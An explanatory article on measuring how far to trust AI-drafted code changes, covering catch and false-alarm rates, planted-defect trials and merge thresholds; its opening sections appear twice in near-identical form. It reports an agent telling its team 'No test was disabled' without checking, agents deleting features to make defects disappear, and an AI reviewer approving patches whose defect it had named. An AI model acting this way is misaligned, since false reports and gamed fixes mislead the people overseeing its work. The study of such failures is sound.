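# Measuring how far to trust AI-drafted code changes: catch rates, differences by domain and merge thresholds

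## What is being measured when a team trusts a code change

Code review is the inspection of a proposed change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. Until recently, one programmer wrote the change and another read it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can search a codebase, edit its files and submit the result, now write many of these changes. How far a team can trust them depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often reviewers notice the errors. A team can measure both rates, but not with the most readily available numbers, such as the share of changes that pass their tests.

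### One change, from task to production

The scheduling software Cal.com had a function for working out time slots that took around six seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, rewrote the lookup, added a speed test and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it enters the shared code. The description claimed that the new version took about 70 milliseconds. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Merged, Not Measured* that three minutes later, one of the project's maintainers suggested a tighter time limit in the new test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin had opened it. Nobody in the discussion reported running the measurement again.

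An AI-drafted change is a proposed edit to a codebase, such as a pull request, in which an AI model wrote most of the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI assistance, where a person remains the main decision-maker, from AI authorship, where the system produces a substantial part of the change. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a single pull request can also combine hand-written scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs, and one label hides that mixture. A team still needs a label and should attach it when the pull request opens, because reviewers may not recognise generated code later. In a laboratory study summarised in the same source, 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code unaided.

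Suppose now that Devin's new lookup had offered a customer an hour that someone else had already booked. (The fault is imaginary; the change is real.) That would be a defect, a fault that makes the code behave wrongly or unsafely. An awkward variable name is a matter of style, and a reviewer may fairly object to it, but it is not a defect. Automated tests usually run before a reviewer decides, and a draft that fails them normally goes back. What matters for review is whatever is still wrong after that, and four quantities describe it:

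- The draft defect rate, d, is the share of changes that contain a serious defect when they reach review.
- The catch rate, c, is the share of defective changes whose defect the reviewer identifies before merge. The miss rate is 1 − c.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly sends back as defective.
- The escape rate is d(1 − c). An escape is a defect that passes review and enters the shared code.

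The reviewer may be a person, an AI reviewer (a model or agent that inspects a change and reports defects), or both together. Each arrangement has its own c and f, and so does each domain, meaning a class of changes the team measures separately, such as database migrations or access control.

Once the change is in production, an escape may surface within a day or never. Teams therefore cannot calculate c from their ordinary records, which contain the defects reviewers found but only some of those they missed. Teams can instead estimate c with planted defects, which are known faults deliberately added to changes, or with an audit sample, which is a random sample of approved changes inspected again in depth.

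A review should count as a catch only when the reviewer names the defect and withholds approval until someone fixes it. In an experiment reported in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), Claude models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Claude Haiku, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question, but the researchers did not code the reason. Whatever the reason, the defect is merged. Rejecting a defective change over an unrelated, imaginary problem should not count as a catch either, because the real defect will still be there when the change returns.

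### What an approval is worth

In a hypothetical example, a team sends 1,000 AI-drafted changes to review. Of these, 8% are defective (d). Reviewers catch 70% of the defective changes (c) and wrongly send back 10% of the sound ones (f). They therefore catch 56 of the 80 defective changes and approve the other 24. Of the 920 sound changes, they send back 92 and approve 828. The team approves 852 changes, of which 24, or 2.8%, are defective.

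The general formula follows the same steps. A change can be defective and win approval, with probability d(1 − c), or be sound and win approval, with probability (1 − d)(1 − f). There is no other way to get an approval, so the chance that an approved change is defective is

d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

which for the invented team is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.828), or 2.8%. The team's escape rate is slightly lower, 2.4%, because it sets the same 24 escapes against all 1,000 changes. If the 148 changes that reviewers sent back all return in sound condition and go in, 2.4% is also the defective share of everything the team merges.

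Written as odds, the formula splits neatly into a part about the drafts and a part about the reviewers:

odds of a defect after approval = d / (1 − d) × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

Before review, the odds that one of the invented team's changes is defective are 8 to 92. The reviewers' factor is 0.30 / 0.90, so an approval cuts those odds to a third. Approval is evidence that a change is sound only to the extent that c exceeds f. If a reviewer rolled dice and sent back one change in ten, c and f would both be 10%, the factor would be 1, and 8% of approved changes would be defective, the same share as before review.

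A team can halve the number of serious mistakes that get past review either by switching to a model that makes half as many or by having its reviewers miss half as many.

| Invented team, 1,000 changes | Defective | Caught | Escaped | Sound and approved | Defective share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 8%, c = 70% | 80 | 56 | 24 | 828 | 2.8% |
| Half the draft defects: d = 4%, c = 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 864 | 1.4% |
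| Half the misses: d = 8%, c = 85% | 80 | 68 | 12 | 828 | 1.4% |

Either way, 12 defects get through. But with the better model, the reviewers are no better at catching defects than before, so more will get through again if the next model does worse on this team's code or the team gives it harder work. A team that tracks only the defects that get through cannot tell which of these improvements it has had.

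The same arithmetic applies to diagnostic tests in medicine, where sensitivity corresponds to c, specificity to 1 − f, and prevalence to d. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A negative result from this test is right 89% of the time when half the population is ill, and 99% of the time when only 5% are. Likewise, a reviewer's approvals may nearly always hold up just because most of the drafts are good.

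The parallel with medical testing is imperfect, though. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but notes that features of the population can shift them. Such shifts may matter a good deal in code review. A stronger model probably stops making the obvious mistakes first, which would leave defects that are harder to spot, so c could fall as d falls. The second row of the table holds c at 70%, and a team that changes models should check whether that is still true.

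### Passing tests

Failing drafts mostly go back before approval, so nearly every approved change has passed its tests. Test results therefore do little to separate the 24 bad approvals from the 828 good ones. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes one kind of fault that gets through, a missing permission check on a code path that no test reaches.

The best direct comparison of tests with human judgement comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real issues from open-source projects and grades a model's patches by running tests. Four active maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-generated patches and 47 human-written ones, without being told which were which, and decided whether they would merge each one. METR included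 the human-written patches, which the projects had already merged, to see how much the maintainers' decisions varied on their own.

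## What is being measured when a team trusts a code change

Code review is the inspection of a proposed change to a program before a team merges it into its shared code. Until recently, one programmer wrote the change and another read it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can search a codebase, edit its files and submit the result, now write many of these changes. A team that accepts one relies on how often the drafts are wrong and how often its reviewers catch the wrong ones. The team can measure both rates, but not with the most readily available numbers, such as the share of changes that pass their tests.

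### One change, from task to production

In the scheduling software Cal.com, a function that calculates time slots took around six seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, rewrote the lookup, added a speed test and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it enters the shared code. According to the description, this cut the time to about 70 milliseconds. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a project maintainer suggested a tighter time limit in the new test three minutes after the pull request was opened. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin had opened it. Nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement.

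That pull request is an AI-drafted change, meaning that an AI model mainly wrote the code in the proposed edit. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separates AI assistance, where a person remains the main decision-maker, from AI authorship, where the system produces a substantial part of the change. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a single pull request can also combine hand-written scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs, and one label for the whole pull request hides that mixture. A team still needs a label and should attach it when the pull request opens, because 28 developers in a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024) could not reliably recognise machine-generated code unaided.

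Suppose now that Devin's new lookup had offered a customer an hour that someone else had already booked. (The fault is imaginary; the change is real.) That would be a defect, a fault that makes the code behave wrongly or unsafely. An awkward variable name is a matter of style, and a reviewer may fairly object to it, but it is not a defect. Automated tests usually run before a reviewer decides, and a draft that fails them normally goes back. What matters for review is whatever is still wrong after that, and four quantities describe it:

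- The draft defect rate, d, is the share of changes that contain a serious defect when they reach review.
- The catch rate, c, is the share of defective changes whose defect the reviewer identifies before merge. The miss rate is 1 − c.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly sends back as defective.
- The escape rate is d(1 − c). An escape is a defect that passes review and enters the shared code.

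The reviewer may be a person, an AI reviewer (a model or agent that inspects a change and reports defects), or both together. Each arrangement has its own c and f, and so does each domain, which is a class of changes that the team measures separately, such as database migrations or access control.

A team may discover an escape within a day of the change reaching production, or never. Its ordinary records contain the defects that reviewers found but only some of those they missed, so nobody can calculate c from them. Teams can instead estimate c with planted defects, which are known faults that someone puts into changes on purpose, or with an audit sample, which is a random sample of approved changes that someone inspects again in depth.

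A defect should count as caught only when the reviewer names it and withholds approval until someone fixes it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models reviewed plausible but wrong patches. Claude Haiku, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question, though the researchers did not classify the reasons, and the defect goes in either way. A reviewer who rejects a defective change because of an unrelated, imaginary problem has not caught the defect either, because it will still be there when the change returns.

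### What an approval is worth

A hypothetical team sends 1,000 AI-drafted changes to review, and 80 of them are defective (d = 8%). Reviewers catch 56 of the defective changes (c = 70%) and miss 24. They wrongly send back 92 of the 920 sound changes (f = 10%) and approve the other 828. The team therefore approves 852 changes, of which 24, or 2.8%, are defective.

The general formula follows the same steps. A change can be defective and win approval, with probability d(1 − c), or be sound and win approval, with probability (1 − d)(1 − f). There is no other way to get an approval, so the chance that an approved change is defective is

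d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

which for the invented team is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.828), or 2.8%. The team's escape rate is slightly lower, 2.4%, because it sets the same 24 escapes against all 1,000 changes. If the 148 changes that reviewers sent back all return in sound condition and go in, 2.4% is also the defective share of everything the team merges.

Written as odds, the formula splits into a part about the drafts and a part about the reviewers:

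odds of a defect after approval = d / (1 − d) × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

Before review, the odds that one of the hypothetical team's changes is defective are 8 to 92. Reviewers approve 30% of defective changes and 90% of sound ones, so an approval multiplies the odds by a factor of 0.30 / 0.90, or one third. An approval is reassuring only to the extent that c, the share of defective changes sent back, exceeds f, the share of sound changes sent back. If a reviewer instead rolled dice and sent back one change in ten, c and f would both be 10%, the factor would be 1, and 8% of approved changes would be defective, the same share as before review.

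A team can halve the number of serious mistakes that escape review by switching to a model that makes half as many, or by having its reviewers miss half as many.

| Invented team, 1,000 changes, f = 10% | Defective | Caught | Escaped | Sound and approved | Defective share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 8%, c = 70% | 80 | 56 | 24 | 828 | 2.8% |
| Half the draft defects: d = 4%, c = 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 864 | 1.4% |
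| Half the misses: d = 8%, c = 85% | 80 | 68 | 12 | 828 | 1.4% |

In both cases, 12 defects get through. But if the improvement came from a better model, the reviewers are no better at catching defects than before, and the number that get through will rise again as soon as the team gives the model harder work. A team that tracks only the defects that get through can't tell whether its model or its reviewers improved.

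The same arithmetic applies to diagnostic tests in medicine, where sensitivity corresponds to c, specificity to 1 − f, and disease prevalence to d. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A negative result is right 89% of the time when half the population is ill and 99% of the time when 5% are ill, although the test is no better. Likewise, a reviewer's approvals may nearly always be right just because the drafts are good.

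One weakness of the parallel is that c may not be stable. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes but notes that features of the population can shift them. Such shifts may matter a good deal in code review. A stronger model probably stops making the obvious mistakes first, and the remaining defects would then be harder to spot, so c could fall as d falls. The middle row of the table holds c at 70%, so a team that changes models should check whether that figure still applies.

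### Passing tests

Most drafts that fail their tests are sent back, so nearly every change that a reviewer approves has passed. Passing therefore does little to distinguish the 24 bad approvals from the 828 good ones. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* gives the example of a change that passes its tests but lacks a permission check on a code path they never reach.

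METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made the most direct comparison of tests with human judgement. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real issues from open-source projects and grades a model's patch by running tests. Four active maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-generated patches and decided whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, as a baseline for how much the maintainers' decisions varied.

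The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Even after METR scaled its results to allow for that, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, and the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. The gap ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest.

That half includes rejections for poor code quality, which is mostly style, as well as for broken functionality or damage to other code, so it is not a draft defect rate. The 68% is also ambiguous. If those human patches were sound, maintainers sent back nearly a third of good work, a very high f, but METR attributes part of this to taste. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable. The agents also had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, and the newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet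 4.5 and GPT-5.

Models have improved a lot since then. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that scores patches against criteria for what a maintainer would merge. Cognition built the benchmark and also sells a coding agent. The scores can't be compared directly with METR's results, because the tasks are harder and each score is a weighted total rather than the share of patches accepted. They do suggest that models are still some way from routinely writing mergeable code for difficult tasks.

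Tests can also pass because someone has weakened them. In one scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a scripted colleague had switched off a test that failed on a real bug. The agent saw 12 tests pass, never opened the file that disabled the other one, and told its team, "No test was disabled." Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI points out, in an analysis of coding benchmarks, that tests from a particular pull request may reject a working solution because they were written to check a different one.

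### Merge rates

The invented team merges 852 of its 1,000 changes at the first verdict, a rate of 85.2%. If its reviewers grow careless, and c drops to 35% and f to 5%, the team merges 52 defective changes and 874 sound ones. The merge rate rises to 92.6%, which would look like progress on a dashboard that tracks merges, but the defective share of approvals doubles to 5.6%.

Data from real repositories give more reason for caution. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes by coding agents. Repositories that had merged few of their other agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged most accepted 84%. The researchers detected no comparable difference in the tests or measurements that came with the fixes. When they re-ran 30 merged fixes, 18 improved performance as much as claimed, three improved it less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain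 or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample is small, and a change in behaviour is not always a defect.

Some changes are merged without any review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub. Much of that reflects which repositories agents work in. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agent ones and 35% of the human ones were unreviewed. Merging agent code without review may also be becoming less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the steady human rate of about 14% by early 2026. Yet in 40.1% of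 cases the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had invoked the agent, which could count as a review or as an author rereading their own work, depending on the definition.

### Reviewers' confidence

Asking reviewers how sure they feel does not help much either. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said they start with less trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. When asked what would be enough to approve a change, 55.2% named their own reasoning through the critical cases for AI-authored changes, compared with 28.5% for human-authored ones.

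People may not judge generated code reliably. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the result is right. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, but reported about the same confidence in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5. Put loosely into the terms above, c was 49% and f was 26%, so a programmer's approval would cut the odds of a defect by only about 30%. Poor explanations beside the assertion lowered accuracy and raised confidence. Assertions are much smaller than pull requests, so these percentages should not be applied to pull requests, but reviewers' confidence may be a poor guide to their accuracy there too.

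The popular claim that reviewers prefer AI code even when it is worse rests on *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026), but the researchers measured neither approval nor confidence. In one repository, they compared each new function with the existing ones and scored the closest match in meaning. Redundancy averaged 0.2867 for agents' pull requests and 0.1532 for humans'. Across a wider set of Python projects, they ran reviewers' comments through an emotion classifier. Comments on agents' work contained more neutral language, joy and sadness, while comments on human work contained more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. GitHub took this to mean that reviewers of AI code "actually feel better about approving it". However, the classifier was trained on general English, so it could easily label a dry technical objection as neutral. Duplicated code also makes software harder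 to maintain but is not in itself a defect.

### Working the answer out again

Kaufman and colleagues give an example of an error that a reader can miss. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The generated assertion compares the numbers in pairs and skips any pair with equal values, when it should skip only the comparison of an element with itself. It can therefore give the wrong result for a list that contains 5 twice. The assertion looks reasonable, but someone who had first written the condition from the description alone could compare the two versions and would have a fair chance of seeing the difference.

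Full human re-derivation applies that idea to a whole change. A person works out the solution from the specification without seeing the draft, then compares the two and explains the differences. This takes far more time than reading the draft, so a team needs a merge threshold, the measured value at which a class of changes moves from one level of checking to another.

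## Measuring catch rates with planted defects

Gerald Weinberg proposed planting defects in programs, which he called "bebugging", in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* in the early 1970s. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system whose operators watched radar screens for hours for aircraft that hardly ever appeared. SAGE occasionally put artificial aircraft on the screens, which kept the operators alert and measured how well each of them was watching. Weinberg imagined a similar system that would insert random errors into a program and hide the record of them from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found those errors would indicate the rate at which he was finding his own.

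Weinberg mainly wanted to train and motivate programmers. Harlan Mills, at IBM, used planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program still contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, credits him with the suggestion and compares it to a method for counting fish. Biologists release marked fish into a lake and see what share of a later catch carries the mark. Mills's formula is

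N = nS / s

where S is the number of planted defects, s is the number of those that reviewers find, n is the number of real defects they find, and N is the estimated number of real defects in all.

Suppose the example team mixes 20 changes with planted defects into 375 ordinary AI-drafted changes. Its reviewers catch 14 of the planted defects and 21 real ones. Since they caught 70% of the planted defects, the 21 real ones should also be 70% of the real total, so N = 21 × 20 / 14 = 30. That means nine real defects got through. The draft defect rate is therefore 8% (30 in 375) and the escape rate is 2.4% (9 in 375), which are the team's usual rates.

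The answer is sensitive to a single catch. If the reviewers had found 13 of the planted defects, the formula would give about 32 real defects, with 11 left. If they had found 15, it would give 28, with seven left. And if they had found none, the formula would divide by zero. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* also gives a modified version that avoids this, which in the symbols above is

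N = (n + s + 1)(S + 1) / (s + 1) − S − 1

and which puts the invented team's total at 29.4. Neither version removes the uncertainty that comes from planting only 20 defects.

### When planted defects are easier to find

Both formulas work only if reviewers are as likely to find a planted defect as a real one. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains the difficulty with a lake that contains chub, which stand for planted defects, and trout, which stand for real ones. Wardens tag 1,000 chub and put them back. Anglers then catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, so the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The number of trout caught can be used to estimate the trout population in the same way only if trout and chub are equally easy to catch.

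The invented team's estimate that nine real defects got through assumes that its reviewers catch real defects at the same 70% rate as planted ones. If they catch only half of the real ones, the 21 they found came from a total of 42, and another 21 got through. If the planted defects are harder to catch than the real ones, and reviewers catch 84% of the real ones, the total was 25 and four got through. Reviewers find 14 planted defects and 21 real ones in all three cases, so the team cannot tell from the trial which case it is in.

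An early experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, gave the assumption some support. Researchers planted single errors in 17 Pascal programs to make 408 faulty versions, then measured how long each version ran before it failed. Planted and real errors were about equally hard to find overall, although both kinds varied a lot in difficulty. Occasionally a planted error corrected a real one. However, the experiment measured how hard errors are to find by running a program, which is a different task from finding them by reading the code.

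Evidence from code reading is less favourable to planted defects. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review short modules of Verilog, a language for designing chips. For 42 of the designs, each model reviewed one version with a real bug, which a language model had introduced while trying to meet the specification, and one with a mechanical bug, which a tool had made by changing a single operator in correct code. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the mechanical bug in 9 of 504. A trial with mechanical bugs would therefore have put the catch rate at 98.2%, when the rate for real bugs was 94.4%. Anyone relying on that trial would have expected only about a third as many missed bugs as there were.

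Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out because the rest of the code is right, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code that the model generated to look right. This explanation would also apply to people reading pull requests, but the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to them, because the modules were only 6 to 134 lines long and the reviewers were all AI models.

### Choosing the defects

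Mutation tools are the easiest way to plant defects. They change < to <=, delete a statement or swap one variable for another, and they record each change. Testing researchers justify such small changes with the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that a faulty program's text differs only slightly from that of a correct one. This assumption fits typing slips, but it fits a coding agent less well when the agent has misread the specification, because the agent may then write a tidy change that consistently does the wrong thing.

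A language model can write the mutations instead. Wang and Chen (2024) compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, and the model-written mutations behaved more like real bugs than the rule-based ones. However, the share that failed to compile was 33 percentage points higher, and the share that left the program's behaviour unchanged was nearly 4 points higher. Current models are much stronger than those of 2024, so compile failures may have become rarer. Mutations that change nothing would do more harm in a trial than compile failures, because a reviewer who rightly approved such a mutation would appear to have missed a defect.

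A team can also undo one of its own old fixes. The defect is then real, and the team knows what harm it did. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) noted that programs with real faults are hard to find and prepare, since an experiment needs both a correct and a faulty version. Version control has made the preparation easier. But a team can only put back bugs that somebody noticed, and most of the older ones were probably written by people. Long-serving reviewers may also remember them, and an AI reviewer with access to the project's history can look up the original fix.

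The most realistic defects come from the coding agent whose changes the team wants to check. The team gives the agent tasks people have already solved and keeps the attempts that pass the ordinary tests but fail extra tests the agent never saw. These wrong patches have the agent's usual style, including its confident descriptions. The team should collect new patches when it changes models.

Someone has to confirm that each wrong patch is actually wrong. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of correct and faulty modules, then found that in six pairs the "faulty" module did the same thing as the correct one and had failed its test only because of how the simulator worked. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the models' 118 apparent misses. Before Mahmud removed them, the models seemed especially bad at catching bugs from one code generator.

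Planted defects can also be too obviously artificial. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark built by injecting bugs into machine-learning code, rates each bug's realism from 1 to 5. Bugs scored 1 are overt sabotage, with made-up comments to justify them. Those scored 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes, such as returning the indices that would sort the predictions instead of each prediction's rank. A team could ask an engineer who isn't taking part to rate its planted defects the same way, then drop the lowest-rated ones.

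Most of the planted defects in a trial should be wrong patches from the team's own agent, with some old bugs to represent the failures that did the most damage. A few mechanical mutations are still worth adding if the team reports their catch rate separately. The difference between that rate and the catch rate for wrong patches shows how much a trial made only of mutations would have overstated the reviewers' performance.

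### Writing the scoring rules first

Someone other than the reviewers should write down how to score each planted defect before the trial begins. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) is a useful model, although it tested whether AI coding agents could repair defects, not whether reviewers could find them. Wynter's team planted 31 defects in 25 of 30 pull requests from ten open-source projects and left the other five clean. One change renamed a function but left some code calling it by the old name. In others, a data module imported a web page's route, which the project's rules forbade, or a new command lacked the test that the project requires.

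The team wrote a scoring specification for each defect before opening the pull request. Each specification checked only for that defect, and the team confirmed that it detected the defect in the changed code but not in the version before the change. When a pull request contained two or three defects, they were in separate files so that one edit could not accidentally remove two.

Agents often got rid of a defect by deleting the new file that contained it, along with the feature the file was meant to add. Claude Fable 5.1, working without help, did this in 44 of 125 runs. A rule that checked only whether the defect was gone would have given it a success rate of 80%, although it repaired the code in only 45% of runs. Wynter counted deletions separately, but the rules set in advance did not cover emptied files or reversed renames. Wynter added rules for both after reviewing the scored outcomes,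 then rescored every run and reported the change, which moved nine runs from "repaired" to "feature removed". Reporting it was especially important because Wynter's company sells the checker that the study found helpful, and anyone who can adjust the rules after seeing the results could favour one side without meaning to.

Rules for human or AI reviewers have to deal with comments. Suppose someone plants a fault in a booking system so that an appointment running past midnight can overlap with another one. The team might write the rule like this:

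- It is a catch if the reviewer withholds approval and either says that appointments past midnight can overlap or gives an example in which they do.
- It is also a catch if the reviewer withholds approval and asks for a test of two appointments that overlap past midnight.
- It is not a catch if the reviewer writes "dates make me nervous here", asks for more tests in general, or sends the change back because of something else.
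- It is not a catch if the reviewer describes the overlap and approves anyway.

Another team might reasonably decide the second case differently, as long as it does so before seeing any reviews. Hesitation has to count as a miss because the author can't tell from it what to fix. The difference between flagging a fault and explaining it can be large. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

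Two people should score the comments independently, without knowing who wrote them. If AI models do the scoring, their scores need checking too. Mahmud used a GPT and a Claude model to judge the reviewers' explanations, and both gave higher marks to models from their own family, by up to 9 percentage points in Claude's case.

### Running the trial

A trial needs sound changes as well as defective ones. Without them, a reviewer who sends everything back would score 100%. Wynter told agents to review five clean pull requests and fix any problems, and ran each model five times on each request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs. Fable edited it in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. These results rest on only five clean pull requests, so a team should include more in its own trial.

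It is hard to be certain that a change is sound. *Fault-Based Testing* describes a real fault that turned up in its short example program while the textbook was being written. One author had been running the program regularly and believed it was correct. In Mahmud's set, all 12 reviewers failed on only one module, because its specification did not match the supposedly correct code. When a reviewer sends back a change thought to be clean, someone should look into the complaint before recording it as a false alarm. The team should also check in advance that every test change builds. Four of Wynter's pull requests did not compile, for reasons unrelated to the planted defects, and a reviewer could fairly have rejected them for that.

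Reviewers must not be able to tell which changes are tests. This is fairly easy to arrange with AI-drafted changes, because the team can open the test changes from the coding agent's usual account, with descriptions in its usual style, and spread them over several weeks. One person who reviews nothing in the trial keeps the list of test changes. An AI reviewer may search the repository for clues, so the list and any scripts used to plant the defects should be stored outside it. Wynter removed every trace of the checker from the projects and their histories before letting the agents work alone. After the trial, the team can ask its human reviewers to guess which changes were tests. If they do much better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

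The team should record how long each review takes, because a catch rate of 70% after ten minutes means something different from 70% after two hours. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) defines the share of planted faults found as a function of time, s(t)/S. If reviewers spend 40 minutes on each test change and 15 on each ordinary one of similar size, they have either recognised the tests or received harder changes than usual, and the catch rate won't apply to their daily work.

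Repeated reviews of the same planted defect are not independent results. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran AI reviewers three times on each of eight cases and found two differences that looked statistically significant until the analysis accounted for the repeated runs. Planting more defects is therefore more useful than reviewing each one more times.

No planted defect may reach the shared code. Some reviewers will approve these changes, so relying on someone to remember to stop them is risky. The safest arrangement is an automatic block at the merge step that checks each approved change against the secret list and refuses any match. The block must act after the reviewer's decision, because an earlier visible warning would reveal the test. The person who keeps the list then tells the reviewer about the defect, closes the pull request and checks that nobody has copied its code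 into another branch. The team should stop planting defects if the block is not working.

### Why false alarms belong beside the catch rate

Suppose a second, stricter group of reviewers catches 85% of the invented team's defective changes, compared with 70% for the present group. It also sends back 30% of the sound changes, compared with 10%. The stricter group looks better on catch rate alone, but some of its advantage comes from objecting more often.

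Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell defective changes from sound ones from the readiness to object. It treats each change as leaving the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Suspicion of sound changes varies around a low average, and suspicion of defective ones varies around a higher average. The reviewer sends back every change above some cut-off. If both sets of values follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

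d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. (The symbol d′, pronounced "d-prime", has nothing to do with the draft defect rate d.) For the present reviewers, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(10%) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.81. For the stricter group, z(85%) is 1.036 and z(30%) is −0.524, which gives 1.56. The stricter group is worse at telling the two kinds of change apart.

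If the current reviewers lowered their cut-off until they too sent back 30% of sound changes, they would catch about 90% of defective ones, according to the formula.

| Invented team, 1,000 changes, d = 8% | c | f | d′ | Escapes | Sound changes sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present reviewers | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 24 | 92 |
| Stricter group | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | 12 | 276 |
| Present reviewers with a lower cut-off | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 8 | 276 |

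Which group the team should use depends on more than d′. The stricter group lets through 12 fewer defects than the present reviewers do at their usual cut-off, but sends back 184 more sound changes, or about 15 for each extra defect caught. That could be worthwhile for code that moves money but not for an internal dashboard. The team can make this comparison only if it has measured both rates.

Actual AI reviewers differ even more in their readiness to object. In Mahmud's main set of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of faulty modules but also rejected 58.8% of correct ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5% and rejected 1.8%. GPT-4.1 would rank higher in a table of catch rates, but its d′ is about 1.9 and Haiku's is about 3.9.

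The calculation has two weaknesses in code review. The curves may differ in width, which makes d′ change somewhat with the cut-off. Also, d′ describes only the choice between sending a change back and approving it, while a catch also requires the reviewer to name the right defect. If reviewers often send defective changes back for the wrong reasons, the team should calculate d′ from all the defective changes sent back, but estimate escapes using the catch rate that counts only those where the reviewer named the right defect.

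### How often to plant

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this by having people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Cutting the share of pictures that contained a tool from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of tools that people missed, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

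Much of the effect seems to come from a shift in the cut-off. When targets are rare, hits and false alarms both fall, and people decide more quickly that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *XRIndex*, a paper on a test for selecting baggage screeners, also says that prevalence appears to change the cut-off but not d′. If the invented team's reviewers grew more reluctant to object, so that f fell from 10% to 5% while d′ stayed at 1.81, their catch rate would fall from 70% to 56%.

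*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes another explanation, that people's attention drifts when they rarely find anything. Reviewers who approve many harmless pull requests in a day would find this problem more familiar.

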